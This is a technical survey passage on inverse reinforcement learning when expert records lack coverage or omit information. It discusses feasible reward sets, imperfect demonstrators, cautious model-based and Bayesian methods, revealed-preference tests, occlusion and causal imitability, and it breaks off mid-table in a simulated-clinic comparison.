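Shaw and colleagues' two POMDPs would produce the same records however long anyone collected data. But most gaps in a hospital archive exist simply because the doctors never tried something. Experts rarely take actions they consider bad, so their records contain little about where those actions lead, which is known as the coverage problem. This matters because a reward explains a choice only if the alternatives would have been no better under it, and checking this requires a model of where the alternatives lead.

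### A treatment that no doctor gave

Suppose every doctor in an archive gives treatment A for a certain disease, and 70% of the patients recover. Treatment B exists, but nobody in the archive received it. On a scale where a recovery is worth 1 and a failure 0, let d be the extra value the doctors see in B itself, perhaps because it is cheaper or less painful. (If they see a drawback in it, d is negative.) If B cures a proportion q of patients, giving A is optimal when

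0.7 ≥ q + d

Suppose B really cures half of all patients, so d can be at most 0.2. The analyst's learned model also needs a value for q, but the archive has no data on it. If q is 0.1 in the model, a reward with d = 0.5 wrongly passes the test, because B appears to be worth only 0.6. B would actually be worth 1.0 to a doctor with that reward, who would have given it to everyone. If q is instead 0.9, the analyst would conclude that the doctors see a drawback in B of at least 0.2, even if they have no feelings about it.

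Allowing for mistakes does not solve the problem. Under the softmax rule, the probability of giving A depends on q and d only through their sum, so the records are equally likely whether a low sum comes from a useless treatment or a disliked one. Since nobody gave B, the likelihood keeps rising as the sum falls. The best fit therefore has q + d as low as the analyst's limits allow, and the prior determines how the sum is split between q and d.

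### Keeping every reward that fits

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, estimate a set of rewards instead of choosing one. They call a reward r feasible if no policy would earn more than the expert's:

F(p) = { r : J(π_E; p, r) = max_π J(π; p, r) }

Here p stands for the transition probabilities, π_E for the expert's policy, and J for the expected total reward over H steps from the usual starting states. An earlier definition, from 2021, required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches, so it can't be checked from any record of the expert.

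Even the newer definition depends on p for actions outside the data, so the analyst can't determine F(p) exactly. Lazzati and colleagues bracket it instead. Let [p] be the collection of all transition models that match the true one wherever there are data and take any values elsewhere. Then

F_sub = the rewards in F(p′) for every p′ in [p]

F_super = the rewards in F(p′) for at least one p′ in [p]

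In the treatment example, q could be anything from 0 to 1. A reward in F_sub has to make A optimal even if B cures everyone, which requires d ≤ −0.3. A reward in F_super has to make A optimal only in the case where B cures no one, which allows any d up to 0.7. The true limit, 0.2, lies between these two values. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from such data.

The covered probabilities are also uncertain, because the data set is finite. The PIRLO algorithm handles this with pessimism. It estimates each transition probability by counting and puts a margin around the estimate, which shrinks as the count grows. A reward is included in the estimated F_sub only if, in each state the expert visits, the lowest plausible Q-value of the expert's action is at least the highest plausible Q-value of every alternative. A reward is excluded from the estimated F_super only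 if the highest plausible Q-value of the expert's action is below the lowest plausible Q-value of some alternative. For example, if A's true success rate could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, the two limits on d move out to −0.4 and 0.8.

PIRLO guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every reward in the estimated F_sub is feasible and every feasible reward is in the estimated F_super. This holds even for small data sets, although the gap between F_sub and F_super may then be wide. An analyst can therefore use PIRLO to classify a reward from another method as feasible, infeasible or undecided. Lazzati and colleagues tried this with hand-written rewards, using recorded highway driving data.

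With more data, the estimated sets also approach F_sub and F_super. To bring both within a distance ε, PIRLO needs a number of trajectories of at most the order of

[H³Z/ε² + H⁶/(ρε²)] × ln(1/δ) × [ln(1/δ) + S_max] + ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ρ′))

ignoring some logarithmic factors. Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that the data-collecting policy can reach, and S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. ρ is the smallest probability with which it reaches a combination that the expert uses, and ρ′ is the smallest for any combination it can reach at all. Halving ε quadruples the first part. The H⁶ term is the price of the guarantee for small data sets, and it grows 64-fold when trajectories become twice as long. The last term covers the wait for rare events. If something happens in 1% of trajectories, it takes about 300 of them to be 95% sure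 of seeing it once.

These trajectories must come from someone who takes the expert's actions at least some of the time and preferably tries others too. Lazzati and colleagues also assume a separate set of expert demonstrations. Its required size does not depend on ε, because their expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step, so seeing that action once is enough to know it.

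A hospital archive often records only experts' decisions. For that case, Lazzati and colleagues prove that every reward function in F_sub gives the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative. An untried action might lead to exactly the same outcomes as the expert's, and then only a lower immediate reward could make it worse. This excludes explanations in which the expert gives up immediate reward for a later benefit. A doctor may order a painful biopsy so that treatment is better later, but if no doctor in the archive ever skipped the biopsy, the analyst can't certify any reward function that gives skipping it a higher immediate reward. A little outside knowledge can help a lot. For example, if another hospital had given B and cured half its patients, the analyst could be sure that d = 0.1 is feasible.

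All these proofs are for a finite number of visible states.

### Learning from doctors who are not optimal

A colleague who sometimes gives B would provide the missing data, but if A is the better treatment, that colleague is not an optimal expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the requirement that anyone be optimal. They give each demonstrator k a limit ε_k on how far they fall short of the best policy, and keep the rewards that respect all the limits:

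max_π J(π; r) − J(π_k; r) ≤ ε_k for every k

Suppose one doctor always gives A, another always gives B, and neither loses more than 0.1 by doing so. The second doctor's patients show that q is 0.5. The first doctor's choice then implies that d is at most 0.3, and the second's implies that it is at least 0.1. Records from these two imperfect doctors therefore bound d from above and below, which records from perfect doctors could not do, however many there were.

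Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set, as long as the limits are correct. Kim and colleagues also prove two results about how close the set is to the one an optimal expert would give. The first bounds the error by the distance between the optimal expert's behaviour and some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour, plus the ε of that mixture. The second requires every seriously wrong reward to break at least one demonstrator's limit, but no demonstrator has to be nearly optimal.

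They tested the second case on a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. With one demonstrator, the optimal policy fell 0.389 short of the best possible under the learned reward, and with 20 it fell 0.043 short. A maximum-entropy method's shortfall barely dropped, from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method fits a reward to what the demonstrators do most often, and most of them ignore any given portal. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score sequences of tool calls. With one demonstrator, the model preferred the correct sequence to one with a single error 64% of the time, and with all five it did so 75% of the time.

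The weak point is choosing the ε_k, because nobody knows how far each doctor in a hospital falls short, and a limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while watching performance on held-out data. The set still contains useless rewards, such as a constant one, so they choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a poor baseline policy. The theorems assume a finite number of visible states, and the tests also used visible states.

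### Fitting one reward inside a cautious model

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, return a single reward. They first learn a transition model P̂ from recorded transitions, and then look for the reward parameters θ that make the expert's actions most probable:

maximise over θ: L(θ) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

where π_θ is the policy that maximises, inside P̂, the discounted total of r(s, a; θ) + U(s, a) plus the policy's entropy. U is a penalty that grows more severe where the model is uncertain. To set it, they train several neural networks to predict the next state and use the largest predicted spread. The algorithm alternates between a small improvement to the policy and a small change to the reward, so it never has to solve the planning problem completely.

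L(θ) is awkward to maximise, because the expert acted in the real environment and π_θ plans in the model. Zeng and colleagues replace it with a simpler objective L̂(θ), the expert's total reward (including U) in the real environment minus the best value attainable in the model. They prove that

|L(θ) − L̂(θ)| ≤ γC/(1 − γ) × E_expert[ ‖P(·|s, a) − P̂(·|s, a)‖₁ ]

where C is a constant that depends on the size of the rewards and penalties. The average on the right runs only over states and actions that the expert visits. To get within ε of the highest possible L, the number of transitions has to grow roughly with the number of state-action pairs the expert visits, times the number of states the expert visits, divided by ε². Treatment B doesn't enter into it.

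This is compatible with the result of Lazzati and colleagues, who need data on other actions to narrow down the reward, because Zeng and colleagues' guarantee is about prediction. They guarantee that the learned reward predicts the expert almost as well as any reward could, when the prediction comes from planning in the penalised model. In the treatment example, for any q, the analyst can find a d that predicts the expert this well. The guarantee doesn't cover what the reward would imply if the model were correct about B.

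The penalty can even make the reward less certain. With q correctly set at 0.5 and a penalty of 0.3 on B, giving A is optimal in the model whenever 0.7 ≥ 0.5 + d − 0.3, so d can be as high as 0.5, compared with 0.2 without the penalty. Caution about B is appropriate for an agent trained in this model, but the analyst has attributed some of the doctors' behaviour to a caution they may not share.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with 5,000 expert samples and a separate set of transitions. The "medium" transitions come from a partly trained controller, the "medium-replay" transitions from its training history, and the "medium-expert" transitions from a mixture of its behaviour and expert behaviour. The table shows the average return as a percentage of the expert's.

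| Method and transition data | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, medium | 70 | 63 | 74 |
| Zeng and colleagues, medium-replay | 87 | 76 | 74 |
| Zeng and colleagues, medium-expert | 95 | 92 | 78 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 80 | 37 | 43 |

The method did best with the data that best covered the expert's behaviour, as the theory predicts. It beat all three rivals on HalfCheetah and Walker2d but never did so on Hopper. Zeng and colleagues also used the reward learned from the medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, and an agent trained on those labels did about as well as before. This is some evidence that the reward itself is useful, although the robot and its physics had not changed. The robots' states were visible in all these tests.

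### A prior on how well the expert knows the world

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get caution without designing a penalty. They treat the transition model P̂ as the expert's own model of the environment and infer it together with the reward. Their prior favours models that predict the recorded transitions well, which leads to the objective

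E_data[ log π(a | s) + λ log P̂(s′ | s, a) ]

The analyst chooses λ according to how accurate they believe the expert's model to be. Setting λ = 1 gives the visible-state version of Makino and Takeuchi's joint likelihood. When λ is near 0, only the expert's actions count, and the model can become inaccurate.

The argument that a large λ produces cautious policies takes four steps.

1. For a softmax policy with entropy in its objective, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V is the log of the sum of the exponentiated Q-values.
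2. By definition, Q(s, a) is R(s, a) plus γ times the average of V(s′) under P̂. Substitute this for Q and add up the discounted terms along an expert trajectory.
3. Each V(s_t) after the first nearly cancels against the prediction of it one step earlier. What remains is

   E_expert[ Σ_t γᵗ R(s_t, a_t) ] − E[ V(s₀) ] + error

   where the error compares the average V(s′) under P̂ and under the true dynamics, at the states and actions the expert visits.
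4. If λ is large, P̂ has to be accurate there, so the error is negligible.

The first remaining term is the expert's total reward in the real environment, which doesn't depend on P̂. The second is minus the total reward an agent could achieve in the model. Maximising the objective over P̂ therefore makes the model as unfavourable as possible to the agent. λ prevents this where there are data, but elsewhere the model becomes a worst case, and an agent trained in it learns to stay near the expert's behaviour.

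In the treatment example, this pushes q down to 0. That is a safe assumption for an agent that has to treat patients, but it allows any d up to 0.7, the same limit as F_super. It also assumes the doctors believe that B never works, for which the archive has no evidence. Wei and colleagues show that reward and dynamics cannot be identified separately without a suitable prior. Any other model P′, paired with the reward R − γ(P′ − P̂)V, gives the same Q-values and policy. Their prior helps only where there are transitions to predict.

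One example shows the effect of λ on a grid of 25 squares, where an expert travels from one corner to the opposite one. With λ = 0.001, the inferred model allowed illegal diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. A two-stage method also produced illegal moves, but in random directions. With λ at 0.5 or 10, there were fewer illegal moves, and the inferred reward was concentrated around the true goal. The results for 0.5 and 10 differed little.

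On the MuJoCo robots, with ten expert trajectories, at least one of Wei and colleagues' two algorithms came first in six of nine settings and close to first in two more. Zeng and colleagues' method was clearly best in the ninth, HalfCheetah with medium-replay data. Wei and colleagues suspect that those data cover the expert's behaviour so poorly that worst-case training became too cautious. The full algorithm usually did better than a simplified version for large λ, but its training was less stable.

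Both algorithms return the most probable reward and model rather than the whole posterior. The scores measure how well the resulting agent performs. Wei and colleagues also bound the gap between that agent and the expert, but the bound includes a factor C, the largest ratio of the agent's visit frequency to the expert's over all states and actions. If the agent ever gives treatment B, C is infinite and the bound doesn't limit the gap. The proofs and tests again use visible states.

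### What would have to change for beliefs

In one respect, coverage is easier to achieve when the state is hidden, because the dynamics of a POMDP depend on the hidden state and the action, not on the belief. An expert in the tiger problem who opens doors only at a lead of two still shows what happens after a door opens, and the same probabilities apply to someone who opens one at even odds. If the list of hidden states is right, the analyst therefore doesn't need data from every belief, but the effects of an action that nobody took remain unknown at all of them.

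Feasible sets are harder to define. PIRLO counts transitions between states, which is impossible when nobody recorded the states. The collection [p] would have to include every POMDP that predicts the same observations, even those with the state labels swapped. In the swapped version of the tiger problem, the sounds are right only 15% of the time, so an expert who has heard the tiger on the left twice believes it is on the right, and opens the right-hand door. That is a terrible choice under the true reward, so the true reward is not feasible under every model, and F_sub would exclude it. The analyst would first have to fix the labels, for instance by assuming that the sounds are right more often than not. Checking whether a reward is feasible would also, again, involve infinitely many beliefs.

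The inequalities of Kim and colleagues would keep their form in a POMDP, because the value of a fixed policy is still a weighted sum of the rewards. But the analyst would have to solve a POMDP to find the best policy for each candidate reward, and estimate how often each demonstrator was in each hidden state.

The argument for robust policies would need an extra step when states are hidden. The sum still nearly cancels if beliefs replace states, with an error that depends on how well the model predicts the next observation. But the first term, the expert's total reward, becomes the sum of γᵗR(b_t, a_t), and the analyst computes the beliefs b_t from the learned dynamics. Changing the dynamics can therefore raise this term by changing what the expert supposedly believed. For example, if the model overestimates the accuracy of a test, a doctor's treatments can look better judged than they were.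 Fitting would no longer move the dynamics only towards the worst case, so a strong prior might not be enough to produce a cautious policy.

### Testing whether any reward fits

All the methods so far assume that the expert has a reward and pursues it at least fairly well. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020) test that assumption for a decision-maker who can't see the state. The decision-maker faces a stopping problem, such as how long to test a patient before settling on a diagnosis, and the hidden state does not change. The method comes from revealed preference theory in economics, which infers what people want from what they choose.

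Here the analyst knows the true state and the final choice in many cases, but not the evidence or how reliable it was, which is the reverse of the position in earlier sections. One example is an archive in which a later biopsy settled every diagnosis. The analyst also needs at least two settings that differ only in the penalty for a wrong choice.

Suppose half of all patients have the disease, and two clinics use the same test. Clinic 1 uses one test per patient and is right 75% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Clinic 2 uses 3.2 tests on average and is right 90% of the time. If a test costs 1 and a wrong diagnosis costs L₁ at the first clinic and L₂ at the second, neither should gain by adopting the other's strategy:

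0.25 L₁ + 1 ≤ 0.10 L₁ + 3.2, so L₁ is at most 14.7

0.10 L₂ + 3.2 ≤ 0.25 L₂ + 1, so L₂ is at least 14.7

The recorded data leave a set of possible costs, all of which explain the data equally well. This set can be empty. If a third clinic averaged five tests and was right only 85% of the time, no positive cost of error could explain why it ran more tests than clinic 2 but was right less often.

The general test has two parts. The first, called "no improving action switches", requires that among all cases that received choice a, no other choice b would have cost less on average:

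Σ_x p(x | a) [ s(x, a) − s(x, b) ] ≤ 0

where s(x, a) is the cost of choosing a when the truth is x. The second, "no improving attention cycles", requires that no exchange of strategies between settings would lower the total cost of errors. It works even if the analyst doesn't know what the evidence cost. In the example, it would show only that L₁ is no greater than L₂.

Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy build on a 2015 result by the economists Caplin and Dean to prove that the data pass both parts if and only if some set of costs makes the behaviour optimal. They treat the whole sequence of observations up to the stopping time as one large observation, since applying Bayes' theorem once to the full sequence gives the same final belief as updating step by step. Their main theorem assumes infinitely many cases, but they also bound the error rate for finite samples.

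However, "optimal" has a narrow meaning here, because the test compares each strategy only with those used in the other settings. For example, L₁ = 2 passes, even though clinic 1 could then lower its average cost from 1.5 to 1 by guessing without testing anyone. No clinic in the data does that, so the test doesn't consider it. Leaving out untried strategies is how the test avoids the coverage problem. Adding more settings with different costs narrows the set.

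When the cost of evidence is unknown, there is also a trivial solution in which evidence is free and every outcome is equally good. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* recommends excluding it by requiring the inequalities to hold with some margin. The analyst chooses the size of the margin.

In simulations with three settings and 100,000 cases in each, the true costs lay inside the estimated set. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also computed a single best estimate by maximising the margin, using 100 settings, four possible states and ten million cases per setting. Its error was about 4% at the best value of a tuning parameter, but they found that value by comparing the estimates with the true costs, which an analyst would not know. The simulated decision-makers were also optimal. When a real clinic differs from its neighbours in the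 quality of its diagnostic tests as well as in the cost of an error, it could fail the test for optimality even if its doctors make the best possible use of their evidence.

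## What if the expert saw something the data do not record?

Benac and colleagues imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data set omits blood pressure, the doctors seem to be wrong a quarter of the time. An analyst could accept these apparent errors as real, or trust the doctors and conclude that the data are missing something. Benac and colleagues assume the doctors were right and ask how much information must be missing.

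### The smallest change that explains the choices

Their method gives each episode n, such as one patient's stay, its own set of numbers z_n. These stand for whatever the doctors knew about that patient and the data omit. The reward r can depend on z_n as well as on the recorded observation x and the action a. The problem is then to

minimise over z and r: Σ_n ‖z_n‖

subject to Σ_n,t d(a_nt, π*(z_n, x_nt)) ≤ ζ

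Here π* is the optimal policy for the reward, and d measures how badly it matches the recorded action at step t, for instance by the negative log of that action's probability. The analyst chooses ζ, the total mismatch to tolerate. If every z_n is zero, this is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and the mismatch can't fall below a certain level because a single policy has to treat patients with identical records the same way. To get below that level, some z_n must be nonzero. A perfect match is always possible, since z_n could encode the patient's entire list of treatments, so the interesting question is how little information z_n can carry and still keep the mismatch within ζ.

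The size of z_n is meaningless unless the analyst fixes how it enters the reward. Suppose the reward contained the product φz, with φ a weight that the algorithm also fits. Making φ a thousand times larger and z a thousand times smaller would change nothing else. Benac and colleagues therefore use

r(z_n, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k exp(−‖x − μ_k‖² / 2σ²) z_n,k,a

where r̄ is a base reward that all episodes share and each μ_k is a point in the space of observations. The exponential, a Gaussian kernel, equals 1 at μ_k and fades with distance at a rate set by σ. Each coefficient z_n,k,a is then the amount by which action a becomes more or less rewarding near μ_k in episode n, and ‖z_n‖ is the sum of their absolute values.

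Training has two phases. In the first, every z_n is zero, and the algorithm fits r̄ and a network of Q-values to the recorded actions. It has no model of the transitions, so it penalises Q-values that violate the Bellman equation on the recorded steps. In the second, it freezes r̄ and fits the coefficients and the points μ_k, while still adjusting the Q-values. One penalty keeps the coefficients few and small. Another keeps the Q-values for z = 0 close to those from the first phase, so that any better fit has to come from the coefficients.

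The blood pressure example can be worked by hand. Benac and colleagues use a softmax policy with a temperature of 0.3, which corresponds to a β of about 3.3. In the first phase, the reward for B exceeds the reward for A by 0.3 × ln 3 = 0.33, which gives B a probability of 0.75. Giving every recorded choice a probability of 0.99 would require a difference of 0.3 × ln 99 = 1.38. The patients who received B would then need a change of 1.05, and those who received A would need 1.71 because their difference has to reverse. The average change is 1.21. Halving the temperature would halve this number, so Benac and colleagues hold the temperature fixed when comparing the sizes of changes. The base reward still ranks B above A for everyone, which is wrong for a quarter of the patients.

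### Simulated mazes, simulated tumours and intensive care

Benac and colleagues tested the method on three navigation tasks and a cancer simulator, with 500 expert trajectories each, and on real intensive care records. In the navigation tasks, the learner sees only the agent's position, and a hidden variable determines whether the agent should turn left or right at a fork. The table gives the percentage of recorded actions that each method matched. For navigation, it counts only the actions at the forks, since both methods matched at least 99.6% of the other actions.

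| Test | What the learner sees | Ordinary method | With coefficients | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one fork | Position | 67.9 | 99.6 | 1.2 |
| Navigation, two forks, one hidden variable | Position | 59.6 | 98.4 | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two forks, two hidden variables | Position | 59.4 | 97.1 | 2.7 |
| Cancer | All but one tissue measurement | 93.7 | 97.7 | 0.54 |
| Cancer | Time and two tissue measurements | 91.7 | 97.2 | 0.91 |
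| Cancer | Time only | 87.9 | 96.3 | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | All recorded variables | 63.2 | 89.4 | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Time and weak predictors | 55.2 | 90.7 | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Time only | 54.8 | 90.2 | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, the size roughly follows the number of hidden variables. The coefficients also fall into two groups when there is one variable and four when there are two, which matches the true contexts. The figure of 1.1 is a little surprising, because the size adds up coefficients from different places. Steering the agent at two forks instead of one should therefore roughly double the size, even if the same variable controls both. Perhaps one wide kernel covered both forks, or the Q-value network, which takes z_n as an input, used coefficients from one fork to predict the choice at the other. Benac and colleagues warn that the size is meaningful only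 if violations of the Bellman equation stay small, but their results don't list them.

The same task shows a problem with the method when experts act on beliefs. Anyone who remembered which way the agent turned at the first fork could predict the second turn without any missing information. The method uses only the current observation, so it would treat last week's test result as missing even if the chart contains it. An analyst who knows the dynamics could use the expert's belief in place of x.

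In the cancer simulator, the expert decides each month for 30 months whether to give chemotherapy. Given only the time, the ordinary method did badly around months 3, 9 and 22, and the new method made its largest changes near those months. These changes could help an analyst find where a data set lacks information the expert used.

The intensive care data cover about 100,000 recorded steps from 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure. Doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither. Adding weak predictors to the time variable barely changed the size, while adding all the variables cut it by more than half. This is the best evidence that the size reflects information relevant to the decisions and not just the number of columns in the data. The 90% accuracy is less impressive because the algorithm fits z_n to the same actions it then has to match. With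 30 kernels and four actions, it has 120 coefficients for a stay of about 60 decisions.

The estimate is meant as a lower limit on how much information is missing, assuming the doctors were near-optimal and shared one reward. The true amount may be larger, because the doctors may also have seen things that never changed a decision. The estimate can also be too high if the algorithm stops before it finds the smallest coefficients. If the doctors made mistakes or had different preferences, the coefficients reflect that too. The 5.63 that remains with all variables included could come from unrecorded bedside impressions or from disagreement among the doctors. The method also cannot identify the missing facts, because low blood pressure and an allergy to B would lead to the same coefficients.

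### When something blocked the analyst's view

A blocked view is easier to handle in one respect, because the analyst knows when the gaps occurred. Bogert and Doshi (2014), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, studied a robot that must slip past two patrolling robots after watching part of their circuit. Their method compares the patrollers' behaviour with a candidate policy only in the squares the robot can see. In simulation, after about 350 seconds of watching, the robot succeeded as often as one that knew the patrollers' true policies. With real robots and about a tenth of the squares in view, it succeeded up to about 60% of the time.

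If the watcher leaves out the hidden squares and the patrollers always turn around out of sight, there are no data on how much they value turning there. In 2017, Bogert and Doshi's *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion* inferred the hidden steps instead. Like Baum–Welch, its algorithm is a form of expectation-maximisation. It averages over the possible hidden paths and refits the reward instead of the dynamics. The number of paths grows exponentially with the length of the gap, so the algorithm samples them by redrawing one hidden step at a time given the steps around it. Redrawing a single robot's state and action together worked best when little was visible. Redrawing larger groups of steps took so long that many runs hit the 25-minute limit.

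The Bayesian version comes from Suresh and Doshi, in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*. If Y is the visible part of a trajectory and Z a possible hidden part, the likelihood of a reward R is

P(Y | R) = Σ_Z P(Y, Z | R)

Suppose a patroller goes round a corner and reappears six steps later. The probability of that timing might be 0.6 if its reward is higher for turning back after three squares, and 0.05 if its reward is higher for turning back after six. The timing favours the nearer turning point by 12 to 1, even though nobody saw the turn.

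Suresh and Doshi shorten the sum by searching forwards from the last visible step and backwards from the next visible one, keeping only what both searches reach. Their sum also covers the true states and actions behind each sensor reading, weighted by the probability of that reading. They then find the most probable reward by gradient ascent. On a 16-square grid where a drone tracks a fugitive through forest, the estimated weights were −0.72 and −0.84 for two places to avoid and 0.69 for the goal, compared with true weights of −0.5, −1 and 0.1. The order was right, but the goal's weight was far too large.

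Their larger test used 12 recordings of a person sorting onions, with sensor errors about 30% of the time. A robot that used the learned reward sorted 41 of 50 artificial onions correctly, while a robot trained with an extended version of the earlier gap-filling method sorted 31 correctly. The new method was also more than ten times faster on this task, but it requires the analyst to know the sensor's error rates. *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Learned Observation Model* (Arora, Doshi and Banerjee, 2023) estimates those rates from the data. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Process for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (Bogert and Doshi, 2022) adds a model of other things in the scene that the sensors pick up along with the expert.

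These methods assume that the expert sees the state, but the sum also works for an expert with beliefs. Suppose a tiger expert hears the tiger on the left, then hears a second sound that the record has lost. The second sound came from the left with probability 0.745, which would put the belief at 0.97. Otherwise the belief went back to 0.5. The likelihood of the next action a is

0.745 × P(a | 0.97, R) + 0.255 × P(a | 0.5, R)

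If the expert now opens the right-hand door, the missing sound almost certainly came from the left, because opening a door at even odds would be reckless. If the expert listens again instead, the analyst has to track both possible beliefs until the expert opens a door. The number of beliefs to track can grow exponentially with the number of lost observations.

### When the learner will see less than the expert did

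Even a complete record can mislead a learner that must act with less information than the expert had. Osa and colleagues describe a robot that cannot see an obstacle and copies a person who walks around it. The robot keeps making the detour after the obstacle is gone.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives a cleaner example, a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end it is, while the student starts in the middle and sees only the nearby squares. The student should walk to one end and turn back if the goal isn't there. But the teacher goes left in half the demonstrations and right in the other half, so a student who copies the teacher moves at random in most squares. If each end is 20 squares away, a random walk takes about 400 steps on average to reach one of them.

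*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio et al.) uses a tiger problem in which the expert knows where the tiger is and always opens the other door. A learner who copies the expert without knowing where the tiger is opens doors at random and earns −45 on average. If a single sound revealed the tiger's location, a learner who listened first would earn 9, ignoring discounting. But the expert never listens in the demonstrations, so the data provide no evidence about the penalty for listening.

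Their solution has three steps. The first is Bayesian inference of the reward, using a softmax likelihood that accounts for the hidden condition the expert knew about. The second sets the reward for exploratory states, such as those where the agent hears the tiger, to k times the highest possible reward, with a prior over k. In the tiger problem, the highest reward is 10, so a reward of −1 corresponds to k = −0.1. In the third step, the agent plans as it would in a POMDP, updating a belief about the hidden condition as it acts.

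In tests on the tiger problem, the agent listened more and found the treasure more often as the average k approached 1. At exactly 1, listening gave the same reward as the treasure, and the agent never opened a door. The same pattern appeared in a larger maze, where a middle range of k worked about as well as a reward written by hand. The designer therefore has to choose k well, and must also list the states where exploring is safe.

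Another experiment by Vuorio and colleagues is directly relevant to the doctors and their blood pressure readings. An expert heading for a reward of 2 takes a route with a penalty of 1 only when a hidden condition closes a better route, which happens in 90% of cases. A method that ignores this condition has to make the penalised route look attractive, and the policy it learns performs worse. When the method accounts for the condition, the learned policy matches one trained on the true reward. Vuorio and colleagues could do this because they had a simulator and knew how often each condition occurs, but an analyst with only recorded data has neither the simulator nor those frequencies.

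### What hidden causes make impossible

Research on causal inference gives exact conditions under which copying the expert can work. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022), Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim start from a causal diagram, which shows what influences what, and a list of variables the learner may use. They call the expert's performance imitable if the recorded data determine a policy that leads to the same distribution of outcomes as the expert's in every world consistent with the diagram. The outcome need not be recorded, so the learner may be able to match the expert's results without being able to work out what they were.

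Blood pressure is a confounder in the doctors' case because it affects both the treatment and the recovery. Suppose the right treatment always works and the wrong one never does, so the doctors cure everyone. A learner who copies their proportions, giving A to a random quarter of patients, cures 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5%. Giving everyone B would cure 75%, and no policy that ignores blood pressure can do better, so the doctors' performance is not imitable.

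Now suppose the doctors never saw the blood pressure and acted only on an alarm, which the data do record. Blood pressure still affects recovery, but copying the doctors' response to the alarm reproduces their results. In general, copying works if the learner can use a set of variables that accounts for every link between the action and the outcome, apart from the effect of the action itself. Ordinary copying is justified in the simple case where the learner sees everything that influenced the expert's choice. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives an example where the learner does not see everything, in which self-driving cars rely on cameras but learn from drivers who can also hear horns and screeching tyres.

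*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) reports that Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim give a necessary and sufficient graphical test. It also considers influences that disappear in some circumstances, as when doctors check blood pressure only in older patients. The original results cover a single decision. Benac and colleagues cite extensions to sequences of decisions (2021) and to methods that infer a reward (2023).

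All of this requires a diagram, and the record may not be enough to choose one. If doctors depart from the alarm in a tenth of cases, they may be making random mistakes or responding to a reading that nobody wrote down. Either explanation would leave the same record of alarms and treatments, but copying reproduces the doctors' results only if the departures were random.

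## Can a mistaken belief be told apart from an unusual goal?

Hüyük and colleagues built a simulated clinic, called BIAS, in which a doctor reads every test result but misjudges what the results mean. Half of the patients have a disease. The test misses it in 40% of them and gives a false positive for 40% of the healthy patients. The doctor declares a patient healthy after two negative results.

Two negative results have a probability of 0.6² = 0.36 for a healthy patient and 0.4² = 0.16 for a sick one. A doctor who knew the error rates would therefore be 69% sure (0.36 / 0.52) that the patient was healthy. The doctor in BIAS thinks that the test misses only 20% of disease, so this doctor takes the probability for a sick patient to be 0.2² = 0.04 and is 90% sure (0.36 / 0.40) that the patient is healthy.

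An analyst who sees only the decision could conclude that the doctor understands the test and tolerates a lot of error, or that the doctor misunderstands the test and tolerates little. These explanations imply very different rewards. Suppose the doctor could instead refer the patient to a specialist who is always right, at a penalty of 1, and considers this exactly as good as deciding alone. The penalty for a missed disease must then be 1 / 0.31, or about 3, if the doctor was 69% sure the patient was healthy, and 10 if the doctor was 90% sure. Teaching the doctor about the test would help only if the doctor misunderstands it.

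More testing would not correct this doctor's belief. The doctor treats each negative result as tripling the odds that the patient is healthy, and each positive result as halving them. A sick patient gets 40% negatives and 60% positives, so the logarithm of those odds changes by 0.4 × ln 3 − 0.6 × ln 2 = +0.02 per test on average, a slight drift towards "healthy".

### What gives the mistake away

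The two explanations predict the same action after two negatives in a row, but they differ on some other records. After two positives, a doctor who understands the test and acts once 69% sure would declare the patient sick. The mistaken doctor would be only 80% sure and would keep testing. That difference alone doesn't establish which explanation is right, since a doctor who understood the test might be more reluctant to make one kind of error than the other.

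A doctor's behaviour after alternating results is harder to attribute to an unusual goal. Suppose a patient's results run negative, positive, negative, positive, negative, positive, negative. For a doctor who understands the test, each positive cancels a negative, so the doctor ends up only 60% sure that the patient is healthy. For the mistaken doctor, a positive cancels only part of a negative. The odds that the patient is healthy rise to 81/8, or about 10 to 1, and the doctor stops.

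Hüyük and colleagues generated 1,000 patient records from the mistaken doctor and compared the same methods as in their other simulated clinic. Belief and policy mismatch are in thousandths. The last column is the error, in steps, in predicting when the doctor stops.

| Method | Belief mismatch | Policy mismatch | Stopping-time error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, with a reward | 83.2 ± 3.0 | 144.0 ± 29.4 | 3.46 ± 0.22 |
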